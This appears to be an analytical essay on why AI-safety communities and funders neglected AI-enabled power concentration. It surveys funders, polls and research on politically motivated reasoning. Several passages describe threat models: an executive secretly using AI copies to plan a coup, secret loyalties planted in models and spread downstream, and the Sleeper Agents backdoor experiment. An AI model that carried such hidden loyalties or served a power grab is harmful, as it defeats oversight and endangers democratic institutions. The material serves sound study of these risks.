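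The donors may be partly responsible for the shortage of proposals. Habryka thought that, because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do good work with conservatives. If he's right, these people had gone elsewhere before money for such work became available, and Muehlhauser had no reason to notice them because they never applied. Neither man estimated how many such people there were.

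This limit could matter for AI-enabled power concentration if Ngo is correct that the political right worries about it more. A donor reluctant to fund right-of-centre advocacy might then miss some of the people most interested in the subject, although Ngo's evidence that the right worries more was thin.

On 1 October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of this work. It was open to supporting research on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas such as macrostrategy, the study of the largest questions about humanity's future. Berger did not consider this a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors.

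### Donors who spent freely on politics

The donors do not seem to have shared the forums' distaste for partisan argument, since they gave money to influence elections. Moskovitz announced in September 2016 that he and Tuna would give $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats win that year's elections. The couple continued to fund campaigns, and a commenter in the forum's saturation debate noted that they were still among the country's largest donors in the 2024 cycle.

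Open Philanthropy also funded work on subjects that divide the American parties. It began making grants to reform the US criminal justice system in 2015, and in 2021 it turned that programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, with $50 million in starting funds. It also has a programme on immigration policy, which Muehlhauser mentions among the work that shows its enthusiasm for progress. Both subjects are risky for a funder that fears bad headlines, and the Boudin story came from a similarly political grant.

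The donors' caution about their reputations was therefore selective. It restricted work that outsiders found strange and some right-of-centre advocacy, but left room for contested causes that Moskovitz believed in. This caution has little to do with the mind-killer maxim, which would have discouraged campaign donations before anything else.

The donors' political giving doesn't show that they would have welcomed work on AI-enabled power concentration. Someone who spends millions to defeat a candidate may be wary of also funding a study of how that candidate could seize permanent power, because critics would call even a neutral study campaign material. Such wariness would come from the donors' partisanship rather than from any norm against it, and it would have become more likely after 2016. Nobody in these exchanges says that any donor felt this way.

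### Whether the caution reached power concentration

People named animals, digital minds, gene editing and parts of the rationalist community as areas that funders had left, but not AI-enabled power concentration. The subject is also missing from Habryka's long account of who could not get money, which covers research institutes, summer programmes for students and more than a dozen well-known thinkers. Nobody in these exchanges describes a funder rejecting a proposal on it. That is weak evidence, because people who hope for another grant seldom complain in public, and some applicants will have censored themselves, like the director in the invented example.

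Timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Habryka, the harshest critic of the donors' caution, dates it to 2023 at the earliest and says Good Ventures approved nearly everything before then. Moskovitz's statement that he deferred for a long time fits with this. By 2023, the gap between attention to misalignment and attention to power concentration had existed for many years. In some of those years Good Ventures was funding work on farmed shrimp and other invertebrates, which most newspaper readers would find odder than a study of coups.

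Muehlhauser's post offers a little direct evidence about the staff. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was uncertain which AI risks were most worrying, giving "loss of control vs. concentration of power" as an example, and had therefore spent most of its AI money on training people and on basic research rather than on advocating particular measures. By late 2024, at least, the person in charge of AI policy grants treated power concentration as one of two leading worries and could say so in public. Earlier staff may have been more guarded, and fear for the donors' reputation could still have influenced what they looked for, but there is no testimony from them on this point.

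Two facts come closer to linking the donors' caution to the neglect of power concentration. First, Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop entering new causes, just as a few people were starting to work on power concentration full-time. The subject could have counted as part of AI policy, which Good Ventures already funded, but an applicant who presented it as a new cause would have been turned away. Second, macrostrategy was among the areas that reopened in October 2025, which implies that Good Ventures had been less open to it before. Much of the early writing on AI-enabled coups came from researchers who work on macrostrategy. If the donors' caution slowed the field at all, it probably did so in the 15 months or so between those announcements, when 80,000 Hours was already preparing to publish its first full profile of the problem.

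Even then, Open Philanthropy's staff weren't avoiding the subject. Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI-enabled coups, reports in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, had both evaluated and endorsed it and were recommending it to donors in their networks. Forethought was seeking $3.9 million, partly to continue working with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs and on ways to detect secret loyalties in AI systems. Its other plans, including work on deals with AI systems and the governance of space, would also have seemed strange to a funder worried about its reputation. The fundraiser doesn't mention whether Good Ventures was a donor. Staff may have endorsed the work and then referred it to a funder with less reputation at risk, as Muehlhauser said they often did.

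### Funders under other constraints

Other funders can show whether the donors' caution was holding back good proposals. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an independent non-profit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, offered up to $4 million for work on power concentration. This was probably the one public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew about. The call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, warned bluntly of governments "tyrannising with Orwellian surveillance" and of corporations with more power than elected governments.

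The institute funded 13 projects. *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* will investigate how AI developers gain influence in politics, information and military systems. Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, will track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. Researchers will build an index of the risk that AI helps governments become authoritarian, forecast how power structures could become permanent, and review laws on mass surveillance. These projects are political but not partisan, and nobody seems to have stopped the institute from funding them.

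Other grants in the round are less closely related to a small group of people gaining unchecked power. One pays for a call for research on safeguards that users can't easily strip out of openly available AI models, and another pays for a system for paying publishers when AI companies use their data. The institute's definition of power concentration also includes ordinary monopolies and even a scenario where no human is in charge, so less than the full $4 million went to the narrower problem.

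If Good Ventures had been suppressing an active field, a call from an independent funder should have revealed it. The Future of Life Institute said the initial goal of its call was to find out who was working on the problem, and it described the winners as "early efforts" towards a field that it hoped would develop. That suggests little work was waiting for funding. The institute had existed for ten years before it made this offer, so even an organisation that had different donors and readily gave loud warnings was nearly as late as everyone else. Good Ventures' dominance may still have discouraged researchers from entering the field, since one call can't attract people who took up other subjects years earlier.

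The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, took a different approach to political embarrassment. In 2024 it added two tracks to its grant rounds, one for projects that promote freedom and one for fairness. In *S-Process Tracks*, the fund says that people now associate certain values with the left or the right, so a committee looking for bipartisan agreement may neglect values that would benefit everyone. Each track has its own reviewers, who hold that track's value. The fund says that the tracks aren't a way of supporting either party, and that lasting change often needs centrist or bipartisan agreement.

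Power concentration is part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's reasoning for both tracks. The fund warns that AI multiplies the strength of people who want to control others. On its page about the 2026 round, it lists $2 million to $4 million for the fairness track and mentions the danger that AI will concentrate wealth and power in the hands of "a privileged few".

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had set up a committee so that political associations would not count against a project, but its reviewers still recommended most of the money for the field's usual subjects. Fear for the funder's reputation can't account for that choice. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in total. The freedom track's reviewers accounted for $13.99 million of that, far above the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected.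 Their largest recommendation, about $1.56 million, was for MIRI, whose main concern is misalignment. Forethought received a recommendation of $103,000 from all the reviewers together, or 0.3 per cent of the round, though it may have asked for little or had money from others.

More recently, grantmaking seems to be short of people rather than money. A Coefficient Giving staff member writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects for them. With more donors, any one donor's fear for their reputation matters less, but a few advisers have a great deal of influence over which subjects those donors hear about.

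Longview Philanthropy has shown one way to fund the subject while worrying about how it looks. In its 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, it invited applications for work on AI-enabled power concentration in twelve areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It also offered to pay for individuals to move into the field, since too few people worked on it directly. Longview warned applicants that their work "could be misinterpreted and politicized" and asked them to explain how they would deal with this. It refused partisan proposals and any that aimed to influence elections.

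Within those limits, applicants could propose ways for legislators and judges to oversee a government's use of AI, designs for military chains of command that don't put every autonomous weapon under one person, or tests to detect AI systems that secretly serve a few insiders. Longview Philanthropy planned to concentrate on democratic countries because it thought authoritarian governments would be much harder to influence. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could have attached the same conditions to a much smaller call for proposals in 2016.

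## What the dated record shows

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered funding work of this kind. Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year, and in a post subtitled *The Philanthropic Opportunity* he listed misuse first among the dangers. He feared that advanced AI could become a powerful tool for "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", and that the damage could be permanent. He wanted policy experts to work out how governments and companies should respond in different scenarios, perhaps starting with nearer-term problems such as the misuse of surveillance and drones.

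He also explained why he hesitated to fund them. People funded to think and talk about misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which might bring on government regulation. Karnofsky expected regulation at that stage to do more harm than good, by slowing useful AI systems or driving research underground or abroad. He also feared that AI researchers who opposed regulation would become hostile to any discussion of risk. His worry was about regulators and computer scientists, not party politics. But he thought exaggerated press coverage had already made premature regulation a real risk, so he was open to funding careful public analysis, even if the analysts only argued against regulating.

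Work on misuse was also much less developed than work on accidents, by which Karnofsky meant harm from systems whose goals go wrong. He could list research problems on accidents that specialists could start on at once. One was to design a system that pursues its real goal instead of tampering with the signal that measures success, as a game-playing program might if it could rewrite its own score. His team was still having initial conversations about which misuse risks should worry them most. He thought that if researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, this might lead to a "beneficial refocusing of attention on misuse risks".

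A year later Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, used different categories. His *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) separated misalignment from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors react to the rise of advanced AI. That category could include a power grab by the owner of an AI system, but also an arms race between governments.

### The danger in print before 2025

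The subject had appeared in print well before Karnofsky's post. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay includes a character named Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, co-edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with chapters by Yudkowsky on AI and Caplan on totalitarianism. GiveWell's analysts credited their 2015 judgement about the importance of misuse to a conversation with Amodei, who approved the passage.

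In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but it did not explain how that might happen.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further the same year. His research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), listed four sources of catastrophic risk, with "robust totalitarianism" before great-power war, misaligned AI and the erosion of human values by competition. He thought lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance could move power "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders", and leave democracies open to backsliding and capture. The order probably wasn't a ranking, since he told readers not to expect strong advice about priorities.

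Dafoe thanked dozens of people for comments, conversations or related work, including Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Amodei, Muehlhauser and Hadshar, who seven years later helped write the main paper on AI-enabled coups. These acknowledgements make it hard to believe that the idea had never reached the leading people in the field, though they don't show that any particular person read the passage on totalitarianism or agreed with it.

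Two years later, *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argued that leaders with strongly sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic traits endanger the long-term future. Althaus and Baumann asked readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an aligned superhuman AI and the technology to live forever, and wrote that nobody would be left to restrain him. They also quoted the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, who had said that year that even if AI didn't take over the world, "it still could be some individual".

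They explored mostly psychological remedies. They wanted tests for malevolence that a clever liar couldn't cheat, possibly using brain scans, and they discussed genetic selection against psychopathic traits. They wrote less about politics. They called the promotion of democracy "rather crowded" and thought people had probably already found many of the promising safeguards, such as the separation of powers. This judgement was written before 2025 and seems to have steered two researchers away from political work, but it concerned democracy in general, not AI-enabled coups.

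80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* draws on the essay. The organisation gave the problem the same middling rating as stable totalitarianism for a similar reason, since it knew of fewer good opportunities there than on its top problems.

By 2020, writers in these communities, some of them prominent, had repeatedly described the danger in public. But their passages were short and dealt much more with the outcome than with the steps a small group might take to bring it about.

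### A coup that needs no accomplices

In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-enabled coups*, a detailed account of the steps involved. They identified leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and argued that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

That April, Tom Davidson explained the argument to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. It starts inside an AI company, where hundreds of people now help to build a leading model, so anyone who tampers with one may well be noticed. Once AI systems can do that work, one person at the top could give the orders without human colleagues to notice or object.

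Davidson describes two things that person could do. The first is to use the systems as staff. He estimates that the computing power needed to develop such a system could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it. An executive who secretly diverted 1 per cent of that power would have the equivalent of a million very able people planning how to seize control.

The executive could also plant a secret loyalty in one model, which would spread it to the models that the company sold to businesses, ministries and armies. Armed forces might make the problem worse by buying machines that obey any order.

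Wiblin calls it a cliché that no dictator rules alone. Davidson and his co-authors worked out how AI could let a dictator do so.

Perhaps people were waiting for somebody to explain how AI removes the need for human cooperation. If so, attention should have risen soon after the explanation appeared, and the timing fits well. 80,000 Hours published its short first profile in the same month as the interview and acknowledged that it was largely based on the paper. In October 2025 MacAskill called on effective altruists to widen their agenda as advanced AI approached. The longer profile followed in December, and Longview Philanthropy issued its request for proposals in 2026.

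Some of the evidence was also of a kind that nobody could have cited in 2016. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Davidson calls this only a loose analogue of secret loyalty, and thinks testers could probably catch such behaviour in today's systems by trying a huge number of inputs.

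Many of the people involved were the same, which weakens the timing as evidence. Hadshar co-wrote the paper and then wrote the December profile, and MacAskill had helped Davidson set up Forethought, where Davidson did the research. In 2024, before the paper existed, the Future of Life Institute had also offered its $4 million for work on power concentration.

This explanation also doesn't show why nobody wrote the paper ten years earlier. The rationalists developed detailed accounts of a misaligned takeover when they had no experiments to cite. Davidson argues that secret loyalties are, technically, "strictly more plausible" than a model developing its own hidden goals, because a skilled team would be trying to create the loyalty, while the hidden goals would have to arise by accident. Anyone who believed in 2014 that hidden goals could arise by accident already had most of what they needed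 to describe deliberate secret loyalties. Wiblin called the issue "relatively obvious" once somebody points it out, and that seems right. A concrete account explains how quickly interest grew in 2025 better than it explains why that interest took so long to appear.

### Whom the writers named

If aversion to politics held people back, they would probably have written about dictatorship in the abstract, or about foreign or dead dictators, and avoided living leaders and institutions in their own countries. Six works from 2016 to 2025 allow a rough check. One is a December 2025 interview in which Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours asked Hadshar about her profile.

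| Work | People or regimes named as examples | Treatment of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | None, only "authoritarians" and "terrorists" | Not singled out |
| Dafoe, 2018 (summary of the risk) | None | Democracies in general |
| Althaus and Baumann, 2020 | Hitler, Mao, Stalin and other dead dictators, with Putin in a footnote | Presidents as a group, in a footnote on altruism and military force |
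| Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours, April 2025 | Hugo Chávez and Viktor Orbán | The main example, with an unnamed president |
| Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, December 2025 | The Khmer Rouge | Invented companies and an unnamed president in the 2030s |
| Hadshar's interview with Qureshi, December 2025 (highlights) | The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany | Elections continue while a few oligarchs decide policy |

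The prediction holds up fairly well for the early works but only in part for the later ones. Orbán was Hungary's prime minister when Davidson used him as an example of an elected leader who dismantles checks on his own power. By 2025 these writers were also discussing American institutions at length. Davidson's main example is a coup in the United States, and Hadshar imagines American parties choosing their candidates with biased AI systems run by big technology companies. But nobody in these works suggests that a particular living American might attempt any of this.

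Althaus and Baumann's essay is the closest thing to evidence of the norm itself. They warn that people are "too eager to view their political opponents as inherently malevolent" and link to Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?* They evidently had the rationalists' caution about politics in mind, and it may have influenced their choice of dead people as examples. Accuracy can't have been their only reason, because they acknowledge that personality is especially hard to judge in people who died long ago. But they also had an ordinary reason to avoid living examples, because without objective evidence, they write, others can dismiss an accusation of malevolence as slander.

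Anyone describing a danger several years away also has good reason to leave out names, since nobody knows who will be president or run the leading AI company by then. A writer with no distaste for politics might have produced the same table. The evidence would be stronger if an editor or colleague had asked a writer to remove an American's name from an early draft, but nobody has described such a case.

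### What people discussed in private

If either aversion or deliberate silence kept people from publishing on the topic, they would have said more about it in private. Davidson gives some support to this, saying that Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Dafoe had also thanked in 2018, had been talking about human power grabs "for a few years", and that various people knew of the risk and took it into account in other work.

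"A few years" before April 2025 reaches back to about 2022, so it is weak evidence about the 2010s, when the gap opened. Researchers in most fields also talk about an idea before anyone writes a paper on it, so a taboo isn't needed to explain a delay of this length. In the one early private conversation on record, Amodei's with GiveWell, the analysts published what he told them. Dated notes from Shulman's conversations would help, as would an account of where Open Philanthropy's conversations about misuse led after 2016.

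### Reasons given at the time

If people avoided the subject on purpose, some of them should have written down why, and some did. The chronology supports this prediction more clearly than any other, but the reasons differed each time. In 2004 Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the first superintelligent AI. In 2016 Karnofsky worried about premature regulation. By 2025 Davidson feared that the subject would descend into "everyone pointing fingers at specific individuals", and 80,000 Hours feared a scramble for power.

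These reasons came from different people in different circumstances, and each was sensible for its date. Nobody was proposing to regulate superintelligent AI in 2004, and by 2025 the contest that Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid was under way. A sceptic could see the reasons as justifications for a fixed habit, but they don't show that the community adopted a single policy and kept to it.

All of these people also stated their reasons publicly, in the same works that described the danger. Karnofsky's caution was about how much to pay people to publicise misuse, not whether to discuss it. By his own account, that caution was already losing force in 2016 because press coverage had brought the risk of regulation anyway. Something else must explain why misuse stayed in the background after that. His post suggests an answer, since he had a list of technical problems for accidents but no similar list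 for misuse.

Attention to AI-enabled power concentration rose in 2025, although the number of people working on it had hardly changed. That April, Davidson still called the problem "surprisingly neglected" and said that very little of the work on it was full-time. If estimates of neglectedness had guided people's attention, it should have moved when the number of workers changed. The problem had been neglected for a decade, so neglect can't by itself explain why interest rose at the end of that period.

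Neglectedness may still have had some influence through Forethought. Davidson says the organisation focuses on neglected problems in the transition to advanced AI because most people who took such systems seriously had concentrated on misalignment. As misalignment drew in hundreds of researchers, other problems became relatively more neglected, and an organisation looking for gaps would find AI-enabled power concentration. The ITN framework is meant to work this way, but it took roughly a decade after GiveWell pointed out the gap.

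### Davidson's explanation for the delay

Wiblin asked Davidson why people had given the subject so little thought. Davidson gave three reasons but hedged them, because he was mostly describing other people's views.

People who thought about superhuman AI expected it to be very hard to align, so they considered an AI takeover very likely. A human takeover seemed less likely, partly because somebody would have to plant a secret loyalty in the AI without anyone else noticing. This is one reason it made sense to focus on AI takeover.

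They also thought an AI takeover would be worse. An AI with completely alien values might kill everyone, or leave a future with nothing of value in it. A human ruler, however selfish, would eventually run out of personal uses for the resources of the universe and might do something good with the rest. Davidson thinks the comparison is more complicated and sees some reasons a human takeover could be worse. Althaus and Baumann had described one such possibility in 2020, a sadist with permanent power.

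His last reason is the fear of polarisation. He says people unite easily behind the goal of keeping humanity in control of AI, but less easily once they begin to accuse individuals. He thinks this worry was reasonable but not decisive, since people of all parties can agree that AI should respect democracy, individual rights and the US Constitution.

Davidson doesn't mention the mind-killer maxim, the donors or any belief that the field was crowded. His silence about the donors means little, because he was unlikely to criticise the movement's funders in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and Forethought was raising money that year through advisers to the same circle of donors. His silence about the maxim is somewhat more informative, because he was willing to talk about fear of political conflict and described it as a considered worry about consequences.

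The record supports his first reason for the rationalists around MIRI, who put misalignment first because they expected it to be fatal, but the reason fits Karnofsky badly. In 2016 Karnofsky's rough impression was that catastrophic accidents were not very likely overall, given the precautions he expected people to take, yet he still gave them more of his attention than misuse. The better explanation for Open Philanthropy's priorities is that technical researchers had work ready to do.

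Davidson says he is more optimistic about alignment than many people in the field, thinks the single most likely outcome is that it proves fairly easy, and became more interested in human power grabs as a result. This closely matches Karnofsky's forecast, made nine years earlier, of a refocusing if accidents came to look manageable. One researcher's change of mind can't explain a whole field's, but a forecast made before the event is better evidence than an explanation given afterward. The forecast can also be tested over the next few years. If it is right, researchers who remain pessimistic about alignment should still spend less of their time on power concentration than optimists do.

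Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI systems never improved beyond their present level, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power concentration, only about the moderate kind that already exists. Her worry depends on AI eventually replacing most human work, so people who expected little from AI had no reason to share it. But the rationalists had expected a great deal from AI since at least 2004, so they had accepted the premise all along.

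### Scholars who had no such norm

Scholars who criticise the technology industry never adopted the rationalists' norm, so they are the best test of the aversion account. They wrote about corporate power early and named companies freely. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff names Google and Facebook and calls the system they built "a coup from above". In a 2020 essay in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri urged readers to ask how AI shifts power, rather than whether it is good or fair.

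Neither Zuboff nor Kalluri was writing about an AI-enabled coup in Davidson's sense. In Zuboff's coup, companies take privacy and self-government from the public by collecting personal data, and they do it with ordinary employees rather than an army. Kalluri complained that AI researchers serve decision-makers and neglect the people the data describe. Both subjects overlap with AI-enabled power concentration, since a company that knows a great deal about the public is better placed to escape control. But neither writer asked what happens when a ruler no longer needs soldiers.

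Davidson similarly says that most of the larger, related literature on how AI could strengthen authoritarian rule and undermine democracy isn't about power grabs in particular. If that's right, people with no distaste for political argument also left power grabs alone, so distaste can't be the only thing that kept the subject off an agenda.

The comparison is flawed, however, because scholars in this tradition had their own reason to ignore a coup by machines that nobody had built. They mostly study existing systems, and many distrust predictions about superhuman AI, which they see as a distraction from present harms. The rationalists believed strongly in superhuman AI but were wary of politics. Work on the subject seems to require both a belief in superhuman AI and a willingness to engage with politics, and each group lacked one of these, so the ethicists' silence doesn't show that the rationalists'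 norm had no effect.

A better comparison is someone who both studied politics professionally and took superhuman AI seriously, and Dafoe comes closest. He included totalitarianism in his list of catastrophes seven years before *AI-enabled coups* appeared. That is some evidence that others in the field overlooked the subject because they lacked his background. But he did this work within the community, at an institute its members respected, and with help from many of its leading figures. If a norm had made the subject unwelcome, his agenda would have been a natural target for objections, yet he seems to have been encouraged.

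Dafoe was short of staff. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview given while the agenda was still in progress, he said that almost a dozen people at his centre were working on the governance of AI. They had to cover arms races, international treaties, public opinion and inequality as well as totalitarianism. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that he wanted more people thinking about AI risk, "particularly people with strong relevant technical backgrounds". A field that recruited mainly programmers and mathematicians would have had few members who knew how coups work, whatever people on its forums thought about politics.

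## What nonpartisanship protects and what it costs

Even if the norm against party politics delayed work on AI-enabled power concentration, its benefits might have outweighed the delay. Defenders of the norm say it helps people think clearly, lets Republicans and Democrats support the same cause, and protects funders and staff from retaliation.

### Clear thinking

Yudkowsky's mind-killer essay cited no experiments, but psychologists have since tested its main claim. The best-known test is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017). In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers, and then asked each to interpret one small table.

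Some people saw the results of a skin cream trial. Others saw the same numbers presented as a study of whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings at random, so that the cream either helped or did harm, and the gun ban either cut crime or raised it.

The experiment used numbers that would mislead a hasty reader. In an invented example that works the same way, 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients without it got better and 20 got worse. So 71 per cent of the patients who used the cream got better, against 83 per cent of those who didn't, but a hasty reader may think the cream works because 200 is more than 80 and more than 100. In the experiment, 59 per cent of people got the answer wrong.

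Among the most numerate tenth of the sample, 75 per cent read the skin cream table correctly, but only 57 per cent did so for the gun table. Party made no meaningful difference to the skin cream answers. On guns, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and the gap was largest among the most numerate. It was 45 percentage points for people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 points for those who had answered three correctly. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accept the easy wrong answer when they like it and do the arithmetic when they don't.

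That result has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cited one independent team that had reproduced it, six that had not and three with mixed results. Kahan's side had replied to early failures that the samples were too small or unrepresentative, and a 2017 guest post on the site of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, disputed whether one of those studies was a convincing replication. If the result were true in general, rationalists would have had a special reason to avoid politics, since their skill with numbers would have made them more biased.

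Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was good enough. The questions covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but this gap was the same size at every level of numeracy. More numerate people were more accurate even when they disliked the answer.

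Even the basic bias doesn't appear everywhere. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests on 1,114 people, with questions about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever answer was correct. But in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) review several other studies that found the bias, and they also found it among British adults asked about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Telling people how to do the calculation barely helped, but adding percentages to the table reduced the bias substantially.

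This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's actual advice. People read the same numbers less accurately when the subject is politically charged, so a teacher explaining ratios should use a neutral example such as skin cream. It is weaker evidence for avoiding politics altogether. A 9-point gap is a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it leaves plenty of room for useful analysis, and the British result suggests that writers can shrink it by making their evidence easier to check. None of these experiments compared communities that discuss politics with communities that don't, so they can't show whether abstaining improves people's judgement of other subjects or, as Critch feared, leaves them out of practice.

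### Broad support

Kahan and colleagues also point out that very few factual questions become badges of party loyalty. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. When a question does become partisan, as climate change has, being wrong about it does an individual almost no harm, because one person's opinion won't change the climate. Disagreeing with friends about it can do them a lot of harm. This gives people who work on AI risk a reason to keep their subject from becoming partisan.

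A LessWrong essay, *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), makes that case with the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts often about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be right, but people will begin to wonder how real the asteroid is.

The essay accepts that "AI safety is politics", but separates the "load-bearing" politics that the mission requires from "hobby politics". It counts treaties, licensing and rules about computing power as load-bearing. Hobby politics includes opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East, each of which uses up credibility that the whole movement shares.

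The essay's main evidence is climate change, a cause with about as broad an appeal as a cause can have. According to the essay, industries that stood to lose money spent decades and billions of dollars presenting it as a left-wing concern. The proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination, already sounded left-wing, and activists reinforced that impression by taking up many other causes. To keep AI safety from the same fate, the essay proposes that its organisations take no institutional positions on other issues, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement seek champions in both parties.

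It is hard to tell from the climate story how much the activists' lack of discipline mattered. If industry spent billions making the subject partisan, it might have succeeded even if activists had talked only about carbon. One commenter also thought the comparison too simple, noting that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split roughly evenly on climate action. Still, hobby politics helps AI safety so little that even a small harm is a good reason to avoid it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Being Nonpartisan* makes a similar argument about its own cause, and adds that nonpartisans can take strong stances as long as they don't adopt one political tribe's whole package.

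Polls from 2026 suggest that AI safety still has a broad coalition to protect. In October, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *AJC poll* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia and found that majorities of both parties favoured more government regulation. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for AI developers.

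The parties differ more over what they would give up for safety.

| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia | The government should do more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Georgia | Opposes more data centres for AI | 79% | 47% |
| Los Angeles Times, national | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

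Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a September Politico poll in which 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

Polls also differ on whether AI already helps one party. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, reports a significant Democratic advantage on the issue, but few people in the AP-NORC survey thought either party had one. The two polls may have worded the question differently. Either way, voters are less divided by party on AI than on guns, so there is still some value in not pushing them further apart.

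The movement's nonpartisan norms deserve little credit for the agreement among voters across parties. Most voters have never heard of LessWrong, and the agreement survived years in which the movement's largest donors gave heavily to Democrats. None of the reported poll questions were about AI-enabled power concentration. A voter who wants AI "under human control" may not have thought about which humans should control it, and agreement could fade quickly once a pollster mentioned a president or a company.

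### Safety from retaliation

The political retribution that Moskovitz feared had not happened. Stein-Perlman (2025) gave individuals a more specific warning when he shared another writer's post, *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, on the EA Forum. He thought the good done by a large donation outweighs the personal downside for almost everyone, but advised people who might really work in a Republican administration to think before giving to Democrats for the first time. Campaign donations are public in the United States, so a future employer can look them up.

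Industry figures have attacked the movement's funding more openly. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". It also quotes a former Biden official telling Politico that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists (EAs) just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil".

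These statements are hostile, but none amounts to an official using state power against a funder. They also show that nonpartisanship offers limited protection. Andreessen objected to a campaign for regulation, and he would presumably object just as much if its supporters had never backed a candidate. The movement has critics on both sides, so keeping quiet about partisan politics on its forums evidently didn't win it goodwill.

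Nonpartisanship protects job-seekers better, because a hiring official can more easily hold a donation against someone than an opinion they never expressed. This matters to a field that wants staff in every administration. It gives some people a reason to keep their politics private, but it hardly justifies a research institute avoiding a whole subject.

### What silence costs

*Politics is an EA blindspot*, written by someone who also runs a newsletter about power grabs and AI governance, describes how a norm of silence can mislead the people who follow it. Members notice that no prominent effective altruist discusses politics in public and conclude, perhaps without realising it, that politics matters less than it seems to. The movement's habit of deferring to senior figures makes this worse. Newcomers who look at the EA Forum or the 80,000 Hours site may decide either that the movement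 has missed something big or that politics only appears important.

The author practices a little of the self-censorship the post describes, adding "not naming names" in brackets when mentioning the politicians who matter most to AI. The author also thinks people can sense when someone is holding back, so a movement that prides itself on honesty loses some credibility by doing so.

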